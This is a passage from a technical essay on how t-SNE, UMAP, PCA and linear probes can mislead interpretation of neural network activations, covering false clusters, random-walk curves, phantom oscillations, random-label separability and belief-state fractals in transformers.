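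The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to use the plots. Lause and colleagues also found that every method kept fewer than 40 per cent of the exact neighbours, but the neighbours that t-SNE and UMAP substitute are mostly of the right type, which is enough for recognising groups. Both sides also reject using the plots for quantitative analysis. However, Chari and Pachter found that neighbours in the plot predicted cell types less well than neighbours in the original space, while Lause and colleagues found that they predicted them about as well or better. The teams used different datasets and numbers of neighbours, which may explain the difference.

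One of Lause and colleagues' arguments is weaker than the rest. Silhouette scores were much higher in the plots than in the original space, which they take as a sign that the original distances are a poor guide to cell types. They may be right, since noise could have hidden the separation, but t-SNE can produce a high score however weak the original separation is, so the increase alone is not evidence for their explanation.

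Their recommendation seems sound for activations too. An island in a plot is a reason to look for a group in the original vectors, but it is much weaker evidence that the group is sharply distinct. The island's size, shape and the width of the gap around it are weaker evidence still.

### Choosing the settings

Recent papers on language models choose UMAP's settings in quite different ways. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) applied it to vectors of 2,560 activations from a model doing arithmetic, with 300 neighbours per point. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried every number of neighbours from 3 to 12. For each layer, it kept the setting that best matched the neighbours in the plot to those in the original space, which is better than choosing by appearance.

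*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plotted tokens using 16 measurements for each, and repeated the plot with settings from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000. The researchers dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. This removes many false clusters, but it could also remove a real cluster of, say, 50 tokens, because a setting of 8,000 neighbours might blur it. It also can't correct an exaggeration that appears at every setting.

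Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the links between neighbouring points before the software draws the map. Their method needs a label for every point. A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures whether a point is connected to the others with its label. In the less strict version of recall, a point with the same label counts as missing only if no chain of links through points with that label reaches it.

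One test used three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small ones. At a perplexity of 5, each cluster was fully connected. At 68, every point was linked directly to all the others in its cluster. Above 68, links between clusters appeared, and by 149 precision had fallen to 0.37.

The second example contained 19,029 nerve fibres in eight bundles. The default perplexity of 30 split single bundles into several separate clusters. A search for the best combination of precision and recall gave a perplexity of 606, with a combined score of 0.95 out of 1, but one bundle remained poorly connected. Raising the perplexity to 1,331 connected it but left several other bundles less clearly separated.

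The scores can also help identify which step caused a fault. In one UMAP plot of the fibres, a bundle was split in two, with another bundle between the pieces. The split bundle's recall was very high, so the links between its pieces existed and the split must have come from the drawing step. A second run with the same settings drew the bundle in one piece.

The method is more useful for diagnosing a plot than for confirming that the labels form clusters. A researcher who searches for the perplexity that best reproduces the labels should expect the final plot to agree with them.

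### Clustering before drawing

Coda and colleagues separate the search for clusters from the drawing, two steps that t-SNE combines. They first look for clusters in the original space, then draw each one separately, and finally move and rotate the drawings to make the distances between clusters as accurate as possible. To prevent overlap, they stretch the target distances between clusters using a single parameter, α.

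The table compares their method with the alternatives. The version of their method shown uses Isomap for the digits and the organoid, and principal components for the mouse cortex. The first number is the share of each point's 30 nearest neighbours that the plot keeps. The second is the rank correlation between the distances separating the known classes in the data and those in the plot.

| Data | Cluster first | t-SNE | UMAP | Principal components |
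|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.37 and 0.73 | 0.41 and 0.59 | 0.40 and 0.57 | 0.09 and 0.45 |
| Cells from a brain organoid | 0.35 and 0.93 | 0.51 and 0.84 | 0.47 and 0.63 | 0.14 and 0.91 |
| Cells from mouse cortex | 0.56 and 0.86 | 0.60 and 0.59 | 0.58 and 0.43 | 0.11 and 0.94 |

Clustering first arranges the classes much better than t-SNE or UMAP but preserves fewer neighbours. The loss is small for the digits and the mouse cells but substantial for the organoid.

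The gaps in these pictures are no better evidence of clusters. If the clustering step divides a continuous cloud into ten pieces, α will push the pieces apart. For the digits, the researchers adjusted the clustering until it found ten clusters. The advantage is that readers can see where the separation comes from, because they can check the clusters in the original space and α shows how much the picture stretches the distances between them.

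*EmbedOR* (2025) keeps a single step but changes how it measures distance. It reports that UMAP puts some similar handwritten digits, such as 1s and 7s, far apart. On both image collections it tested, its method stretched short links less than UMAP did, but the method also defined which links counted as short.

### Ensembles of repeated runs

UMAP and t-SNE usually involve some randomness, so a researcher can run either one several times and choose the most attractive result. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, propose showing the variation instead. They ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, rotated and rescaled the plots to align them, and took the median position of every point. They also drew an ellipse around each point to show how far it moved between runs.

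The plots varied much more for some datasets than for others. For one dataset, even the apparent number of clusters changed from run to run, but the median plot recovered the clusters in the original data. By most measures of quality, the median plots were about as good as single runs. The researchers have not yet tested whether people interpret median plots more accurately.

A UMAP plot that barely changes between runs can still show false structure. When Nylund and colleagues applied UMAP to a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters, the plots showed false areas of higher and lower density. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. The runs differed in their random choices but used the same data, so they reproduced the same accidental irregularities.

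Nylund and colleagues therefore also changed the data slightly before each run. Adding noise of 1 to 5 per cent reduced the false structure and had little effect on the average quality of the plots. Adding more noise or using only a sample of the points preserved each point's neighbours less well but often improved the overall arrangement.

Rerunning t-SNE, either on the same data or on copies with added noise, cannot be relied on to show that it has exaggerated a gap. Runs on the same data all use the same neighbour probabilities, which do not change when a constant is added to every squared distance. Noise in many dimensions mostly adds such a constant, so it has little effect on the probabilities. A silhouette score calculated from the original activation vectors and printed beside the plot would show how large the separation was before t-SNE enlarged it.

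## Curves and circles in principal component plots

Principal component analysis (PCA) also draws each activation vector as a point, but it uses a linear projection, much as an object casts a shadow. Two points on an unstretched plot are therefore never further apart than in the original space, so PCA can't widen a gap as t-SNE does. But when the points have a natural order, such as the layers of a network or the steps of its training, PCA tends to draw them as smooth arcs and waves, even if the changes from one point to the next are random.

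### How PCA chooses its directions

Let X be a table with one row for each activation vector and one column for each unit, after subtracting every column's average. The first principal component is the direction of length 1 along which the points vary most:

v₁ = the v that maximises ‖Xv‖².

The second principal component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Software usually finds all the components together using the singular value decomposition of the data matrix, X = UΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, and the points' coordinates are XV. If sₖ is the kth number on the diagonal of Λ, component k explains the share sₖ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …) of the variance. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so whether a curve opens upwards or downwards has no meaning.

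Very different data can have the same principal components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

### Stretched axes and colours

Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the picture, which amounts to min-max scaling each component separately. The same happens when it maps the first three components to red, green and blue. Suppose the coordinates run from −30 to 30 on the first component, −3 to 3 on the second and −0.3 to 0.3 on the third. If they are distributed similarly within those ranges, the three components hold about 99, 1 and 0.01 per cent of their combined variance. After separate scaling, a difference of 0.06 on the third component changes blue as much as a difference of 6 on the first changes red. On a shared scale, blue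 would vary by fewer than 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

Weak components can still be worth showing, especially if massive activations dominate the first component. Printing each component's share of the variance beside the picture would show readers how much the software has magnified that component. Stretching each axis separately can also turn a narrow ellipse into a circle, so a plot meant to show a circle needs the same scale on both axes.

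### Why a random walk looks like a smooth curve

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that long random walks all give nearly the same PCA plot if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. In such a space, any two steps are almost at right angles, so the dot products between positions hardly depend on which random steps the walk took. Apart from arbitrary signs, PCA coordinates depend only on those dot products.

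To find the shape of the plot, one needs the sequences u₁, u₂, … that keep their form when each value is replaced by

2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁.

Cosines do. For uₜ = cos(θt), the result is the same cosine multiplied by 2(1 − cos θ), which is close to θ² when θ is small. A walk of n steps allows only θ = πk/n, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. PCA involves the inverse of this operation, so the variance of component k is proportional to 1/θ², and therefore to 1/k². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, which gives component k a share of

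6 / (π²k²).

The first component explains about 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The table gives the coordinates at five moments of the walk, with the first component scaled to start at 1.

| Share of steps completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
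| Third component | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

Plotting the second component against the first gives the parabola y = x² − ½, and plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Both are Lissajous curves, which are plots of one cosine against another.

Such a plot is easy to misread as showing distinct stages. The first coordinate moves slowly near the ends and quickly in between, covering 71 per cent of its range in the middle half of the steps. A walk with a constant pace therefore appears to start slowly, change rapidly and then settle down. The second coordinate appears to develop and then reverse.

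Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formulas very closely. The same shapes appear even when the noise is not equally strong in every direction, although the curves were rougher in a simulation of this kind in 1,000 dimensions. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows how the effect grows with dimension. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, one in 25 looks suspiciously regular, and one in 500 seems to follow a definite path.

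### Paths through the layers

If the layers' additions to a language model's hidden state were unrelated, a token's path through the layers would be a random walk. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, such additions would be nearly at right angles to each other. If all 12 were equal in size, the first two principal components would account for 61 and 16 per cent of the variance, according to the exact version of the formula. A smooth arc from the first layer to the last is therefore not evidence of organised processing, since a random walk can produce one too.

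According to *the purposeful drunkard*, people have read such arcs as two behaviours, one that builds up with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. These two behaviours are the first two cosines. Its author had made a similar mistake with a method that explores a network's possible weights by taking noisy steps. Every overall measurement suggested the method had settled, but a plot of the top two components showed a striking curve. The author and a colleague concluded that the method must still be drifting in some hidden direction, and recognised the random-walk pattern only later.

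A reader of the post suggested shuffling the data many times and checking whether the real components explain more variance than the shuffled ones. Shuffling each coordinate over time, however, turns a random walk into independent noise. In the simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the first component would then explain well under 1 per cent of the variance, compared with 61 per cent for the walk. The walk would appear to have strong structure, although its only structure is that each position depends on the previous one. Shuffling the steps and adding them up again is a better comparison because it keeps that dependence.

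### Training paths that resemble random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their random walks with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They used the weights rather than the activations, compressed each set of weights to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, and applied PCA over stretches of 1,500 steps. In the middle of training, the curves looked almost the same as those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along the first component, which slightly bent the ends of the parabola outwards. They take this to mean that the network kept moving in a consistent direction for long periods.

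The network reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so it had clearly learned. The parabola looks much the same whether a process is learning or moving at random. The share of variance in each component is more informative, because a steady drift adds variance to the first component and leaves the others looking like those of an ordinary random walk.

The curves need a process that remembers where it was. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk with a pull towards the centre,

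xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

A random walk that is pulled back towards a fixed point by a fraction α of its distance at each step behaves like a free random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, which is about 500 for α = 0.001 but only 5 for α = 0.1. In principal component plots of 1,000 steps, the curves are intact for very small α and unrecognisable at α = 0.1. A simple linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 resembled this kind of walk by the middle of its training.

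If the pull is strong in some directions and weak in others, the weakly pulled directions eventually dominate the plot, even if they are relatively few. PCA therefore tends to select the part of the data where smooth curves are most likely to appear by chance.

### Phantom oscillations

Shinn (2023) coined the term "phantom oscillations" for wave-like components in data that contain no oscillation. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) list three causes: noise, smoothness over time or space, and small shifts between observations.

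A single bump shows how shifts do it. Suppose every observation is the same bump, f(t) = exp(−t²/2), arriving slightly early or late by an amount δ. For small δ, the delayed copy is approximately

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δf′(t) + ½δ²f″(t).

The first component is then the slope f′, which has one positive and one negative lobe. The second is roughly f″, which has a dip with a hump on either side. Both look like waves, although no observation goes up and down more than once. The points' coordinates are proportional to δ and to δ² minus its average, so the scatter plot is again a parabola. Something similar could happen if a unit responded to the same phrase in many sentences, but one or two tokens earlier in some than in others.

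Larger shifts can produce a circle. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) took a random signal of 250 values and made 1,000 copies, shifting each by a random amount and moving the values pushed off one end to the other. The principal components of such data come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. A copy's coordinates on such a pair are close to (r cos φ, r sin φ), where φ increases in proportion to the shift, so all the copies lie near a circle of radius r. The circle correctly shows that the shifts wrap around, but the signal itself is random.

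The general reason is that PCA produces sines and cosines from any data in which the similarity between two positions depends only on the distance between them. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a version of this for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. Dyer and Kording note that PCA on photographs also gives wave patterns, which researchers have known since the early 1990s. Activation maps are grids too, so PCA over their positions could produce stripes that have little to do with what the network detects.

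However, smoothness is a limited explanation because the table applies only to points with an open order, such as layers or training steps, that vary gradually from one end to the other.

| Feature of the plot | Expected from smoothness alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first component changes steadily in one direction | Yes | It is half a cosine wave |
| The second component turns once near the middle | Yes | It is one full wave |
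| Later components oscillate faster and explain less | Yes | Their variance falls roughly as 1/k² |
| Points crowd together at both ends | Yes | A cosine is flat at its peaks |
| A helix with several turns | No | Each component should have its own frequency, but a helix needs two with the same one |
| Odd and even points form separate groups | No | Neighbours are then less alike than points two places apart |
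| The two ends meet in a closed ring | No | The ends should be the points furthest apart |
| A turn coincides with a change in a separate measurement | No | The position of the turn should depend only on the order and spacing of the points |

These predictions are for the typical case, and an unusual sample can violate one by chance. A "no" in the table shows that something other than smoothness is present, but not that the network uses it.

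### Turning points in the training of small transformers

A turning point is central to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), in which Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained 24 small transformers to continue sequences of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule with some noise. The training data contained only a few rules for some networks and thousands for others. A network can solve the task by using ridge regression, which works for any rule, or by memorising the rules in its training data. Networks trained on an intermediate number of rules seemed to move towards ridge regression at first, then away from it and towards memorisation.

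Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions, a set of 8,192 numbers, at 2,203 moments of training and applied PCA to all the networks together. In the plot of the first two components, the paths for intermediate numbers of rules bend towards the point for ridge regression and then turn away to the point for memorisation. They calculated these two reference points from the exact formulas and left them out of the PCA, so the points did not affect the components.

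Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a bend like this could be a Lissajous curve, and they treat it as meaningful only because it agrees with the networks' error on sequences with new rules. In networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, this error fell and then rose, as it should if a network stops using a general method. The error was lowest after about 2,600 of the 150,000 steps with 16 rules and about 14,700 with 128 rules, and the second component turned at about the same times. Networks trained on only one or two rules went straight to memorisation, and those trained on very many learned ridge regression and kept using it.

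The two components explain only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so a path could seem to pass close to ridge regression while being far from it in the dimensions the plot leaves out. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured the distances between predictions without the projection, and the results supported their interpretation. The plot was useful mainly for noticing the detour, and these distances, together with the error on new rules, are good evidence that it was real.

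The exact shape of the paths is less reliable. When Carroll and colleagues used only evenly spaced moments of training, instead of adding many early ones, the curves changed considerably. PCA weights each recorded moment equally, so recording more moments from one period gives that period more influence over the components.

One can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a meaningful turning point. Another reader of *the purposeful drunkard* argues that when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far it has developed. The turn of the second component would then mark the midpoint of that development, which may be far from the middle of the training time. The reader had only a partial proof and advised caution. But if the idea is right, a Lissajous-like shape is not enough reason to dismiss a turning point.

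### A helix in a network trained on nuclear physics

Kitouni and colleagues faced the same doubt about a helix. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each network learns a vector for every possible number. In a plot of the first three principal components, with colour showing the third, the vectors for successive neutron numbers follow the helix.

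To check that the components matter, Kitouni and colleagues kept only the first few, set the others to zero, converted the result back into full-size vectors and ran the rest of the network. Relatively few components recovered most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the network can use the information in the leading components, but it doesn't rule out phantom oscillations. If the vectors formed a smooth random curve, a network could still use their position along it to tell large nuclei from small ones.

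They also argue that the patterns are richer than noise would produce. The vectors for proton numbers split into odd and even groups and show periodicity. The odd–even split is the stronger evidence, because it is the opposite of what smoothness predicts. It also has a known physical counterpart in the pairing term of the standard formula for binding energy, which depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are odd or even. A similar helix appeared when they trained a network on energies calculated from that formula instead of measured ones.

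The best evidence for the helix comes from changing it. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the vectors, altered its dimensions and observed how the network's predicted energies changed. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant, which they compare to the formula's volume term. Increasing its radius made the downward arcs in the predictions sharper, probably because of the term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons. They fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, so the good fit is weak evidence by itself. But the changes in the predictions show that the network uses these dimensions, though the effects match individual terms of the formula only loosely.

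### Circles that networks compute with

The clearest case of a circle comes from networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock. Kitouni and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which the vectors for the numbers form a circle when plotted on the first two components. The researchers then took points from all over this plane, including points that correspond to no number, converted them into full-size vectors and ran the network on them. The plane divided into wedge-shaped slices, and the network gave a single answer within each slice.

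From this map, Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the network averages the vectors of the two numbers and returns the answer for the slice where the average falls. Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle. The average of 2 and 3 points halfway between them, at 2.5, and so does the average of 1 and 4. Both pairs add up to 5. The average of 0 and 5 points towards 6, as does the average of 6 and 6, whose sum is 12, or 5 after subtracting 7. The slices at 2.5 and 6, which are exactly opposite each other, must therefore both have the answer 5. Every other answer also has two opposite slices.

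A plot of the circle alone could not have revealed this method. The map of answers gives a prediction for every pair of numbers, and it would have no slices if the network did not use the circle. Kitouni and colleagues point out that networks can learn different algorithms for the same arithmetic, depending on their starting weights and settings, so the result may not extend to every network that learns addition.

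In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported similar circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year. The days appear around the circle in calendar order. If every order were equally likely, seven points would have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, ignoring the starting point and direction. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. A search through a few hundred planes could therefore easily find an ordered ring of days by accident, but would be very unlikely to find one of months.

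To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's. The answers moved towards those for the substituted day. This is much stronger evidence than a ring in a plot, particularly because some methods are designed to find rotation. Dyer and Kording mention one, jPCA, which can find rotating patterns in recordings of brain activity even when there are none.

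*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The average hidden states for different numbers of characters since the last line break lie on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Similar counts have similar hidden states, so PCA should show a smooth, wavy curve whether or not the waves have a purpose. But removing those dimensions mainly harmed the model's predictions of line breaks, and substituting the values for a different count changed where it predicted the line would end. The model therefore uses the position along the curve. The paper also argues that the winding helps by keeping many counts distinguishable in a few dimensions. That claim needs separate evidence, because a model could read the count from a curve whose waves were only a by-product of smoothness.

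## Projections fitted to known labels

Principal component analysis does not use information about what the points represent. If a researcher has labels for the points, such as which sentences are true and which are false, software can search for the direction that best separates the labelled groups and plot every point along it. This can bring out a difference that accounts for a tiny share of the variance. With enough dimensions and few enough points, it can also find a difference between groups of random numbers.

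### Probes and differences of means

A linear probe predicts a label from an activation vector a by computing

w·a + b,

where w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. If the two groups have the labels −1 and +1, least-squares fitting chooses the w and b that give the smallest total squared error, and w becomes the axis of the plot. A label that consists of several numbers needs one w for each, and two of them span a plane.

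A simpler choice is the difference-of-means direction, the average vector of one group minus the average vector of the other. It can recover a pattern too faint to see in any single unit. Suppose the two groups differ by a pattern of length 1 spread evenly over 768 units, and each unit also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 inputs per group, the difference of means has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true direction, where 1 would be exact. With 400 per group, the cosine is about 0.45, because the random errors across the 768 units form a vector about twice as long as the pattern.

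### Why random points can be separated

A probe can separate any d + 1 points in d dimensions under any labelling, provided the points are in general position, which here means that no single plane (or its equivalent in d dimensions) contains them all. To prove this, one can ask for more than separation and require the probe to output every label exactly:

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to d + 1.

These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. They have a solution for every set of labels unless the points all lie in one plane. With a solution, the probe outputs +1 for one group and −1 for the other, so the plane where it outputs 0 lies between them. With fewer points, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many solutions.

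The line x + y = ½ separates (0, 0) from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with w = (−2, −2) and b = 1. Adding (1, 1) to the same class as (0, 0) makes separation impossible, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

Suppose a researcher generates 300 vectors of 4,096 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and randomly labels half of the vectors "true" and the other half "false". The table shows where the points fall along each fitted axis.

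| | Fitted points, "false" | Fitted points, "true" | New points, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Around −3.7, with a spread of 1 | Around 3.7, with a spread of 1 | Around 0, with a spread of 1 |
| Least-squares probe | All at −3.6 | All at 3.6 | Around 0, with a spread of 1 |

Both plots separate the 300 fitted points perfectly. But the axis is unrelated to any new vector, so new points land in the middle and the probe labels half of them correctly.

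The result in the first row comes from errors in the group averages. Each coordinate of the difference of means has a variance of 1/150 + 1/150 = 1/75, so the difference has a length of about √(4,096/75) = 7.4, which is the gap between the groups. For n random vectors in d dimensions, the gap is about 2√(d/n) standard deviations. With 300,000 vectors it would be 0.23.

### Data piling and Cover's count

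Statisticians use the term "data piling" for the pattern in the second row of the table. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied directions along which the data take only two distinct values, one for each class. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that such directions exist once the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one. There are infinitely many of them. The one with the widest gap between the two values is also the least-squares solution with the smallest weights, which software usually returns.

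A plot in which each class collapses onto a single line is an obvious warning, because real groups have some spread. A projection onto the difference of means is more deceptive, because the two groups have a natural-looking spread even when the labels are random.

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a plane can separate when there are more points than dimensions. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states his formula for planes through the origin. For planes in any position, the number of separable labellings of p points is

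2 × the sum of C(p − 1, k) for k = 0 to d,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Four points in two dimensions give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds the points one at a time. If a separating plane can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the point's side is already settled.

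In 4,096 dimensions, a plane can separate almost all labellings of 7,000 points, half of all labellings of 8,194 points, and almost none of 9,000. A plot that perfectly separates the labels of a few thousand hidden states is therefore not evidence of real structure until the researcher tests the same projection on new ones.

Activations usually vary much more in some dimensions than in others. If they lie exactly within a smaller space, only the dimensions of that space matter, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains. If they only lie close to it, even tiny deviations can put the points back in general position, and a probe can give those deviations very large weights.

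### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new data shows whether it has fitted random numbers, but not whether it relies on something other than the property in question. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech might only learn that "walk" is a verb. Because the same words recur in new sentences, the probe would do well on those too without using any information about grammar.

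Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a version of the random-label comparison for probes. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabel the whole text with these tags. A probe's selectivity is how much more accurate it is on the real tags than on the random ones. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the activations it is given.

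The comparison has weaknesses. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) therefore objects that the control may be trivial for a probe that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own probe reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags. That doubt seems fair, since activations usually record which word the network has just read.

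A control task should randomise the labels while preserving whatever else the probe might be using, which differs from case to case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in the area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.263 for another.

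### A fractal in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) fitted a plane to an intricate predicted shape instead of two labels. They trained a four-layer transformer on strings of As, Bs and Cs from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Their process, Mess3, has three states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 or one of the other two tokens, each with probability 0.075.

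Someone who knows these rules cannot see the state but can calculate its probabilities from the tokens so far. Together these probabilities form the belief state. After each token, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in state j ∝ P(token | j) × the sum over i of [old belief in i × P(i → j)],

and dividing by the total makes the beliefs add up to 1.

| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
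| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| AA | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

A belief made up of three probabilities that add up to 1 is a point in a triangle. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy towards one corner, and the next token does the same to the copies, so the set of all reachable beliefs is a fractal.

According to the theory that Shai and colleagues were testing, a network that predicts the tokens optimally has to keep track of the belief state. They ran the trained network on every possible input, recorded the 64 activations of the final layer and used least squares to fit

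belief ≈ Wa + c.

A plot of the fitted positions, coloured by the true beliefs, closely resembled the predicted fractal.

The counting argument for random points does not undermine this result. The network reads up to 10 tokens, which gives 88,572 possible inputs, but its activations have only 64 dimensions. If beliefs and activations were unrelated, the fit would explain roughly 64/88,572, or 0.07 per cent, of the variation in beliefs. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fit placed all the points near the centre of the triangle, as expected. They also fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and got a similar error and picture when they applied it to the other 80 per cent.

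For their remaining controls, Shai and colleagues tracked the network through training. The fractal appeared gradually, the fit's error fell, and a better fit was associated with better next-token predictions. This is good evidence that training contributed to the structure, but it does not show that the network calculates with beliefs, which they say they did not test directly.

### Where the fractal comes from

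The fractal is a property of the process that generated the data, and the regression uses it as its target. The picture is more convincing because the fractal also appears with principal component analysis, which uses no labels. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 and found the fractal in the directions of largest variance in the final activations.

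The same method showed a different fractal between the attention step and the MLP. Piotrowski and colleagues explain it as a sum of corrections to the belief. Each earlier token contributes a correction independently of the others, and the correction shrinks by a constant factor with each step into the past. Attention can compute this sum in parallel, whereas the exact update must process the tokens one by one. Their formula also predicts the attention weights. A regression onto the true beliefs would probably have hidden this fractal, because regression finds the projection that most closely matches those beliefs.

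Any network that predicts Mess3 well must contain at least a warped copy of the fractal in its final layer, whether or not its earlier layers track beliefs. A linear map turns the normalised final activations into output scores, and for accurate predictions these scores must equal the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a shared constant. In Mess3, those probabilities determine the belief state exactly.

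Shai and colleagues addressed this with another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the fitted positions matched distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). However, the fit failed on each layer alone and worked only on all the layers joined together. Joining them gives the regression at least 256 dimensions instead of 64, so this case needs its own comparison with shuffled beliefs.

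A probe may also succeed because the activations preserve the last few tokens, which carry most of the information about the belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on processes with four hidden states. In the medium-difficulty version, the average error of decoded beliefs was 0.0246 for a trained transformer and 0.0247 for an untrained one (KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match). A probe given only the last four tokens instead of activations had an error of 0.0114. Training did improve how well clusters of activations reproduced the hidden transitions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state process came close to a simple linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

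These networks and processes differ from those in the original Mess3 experiment, where the network did not show the fractal early in training. In later work on Mess3, *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) also found a large effect of training, as the probe's error kept falling roughly as a power law and the fractal became crisper. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a shape. For a process made of several parts, theory predicted 10 dimensions if the network tracks the parts separately and 242 if it tracks them jointly. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell to 10.

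Large language models can show similar structure without any training on the process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models prompts of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models and fitted probes to 1,000 positions in each prompt. One of the models has 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe could fit any labels for those 1,000 positions perfectly, as with the 300 random vectors. The researchers therefore scored and plotted 4,000 other positions. At those positions, probes in the best layers explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs explained almost none.

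They also tried sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous one. Beliefs remained surprisingly easy to decode for three of the four families of processes, so recent tokens probably account for part of the high scores. The full processes still scored higher in most cases, and the gap was larger where theory predicted it would be.

### Directions that decode but have no effect

A probe may read a quantity correctly from activations that the network no longer uses, as in the transformers that count objects. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a further problem in the fitting itself, using the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. A ridge probe adds a penalty λ on the squared weights. Along each principal component, its weight is

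w = covariance with the label / (variance of the component + λ/n),

where n is the number of data points. Without a penalty, a component with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a minute covariance.

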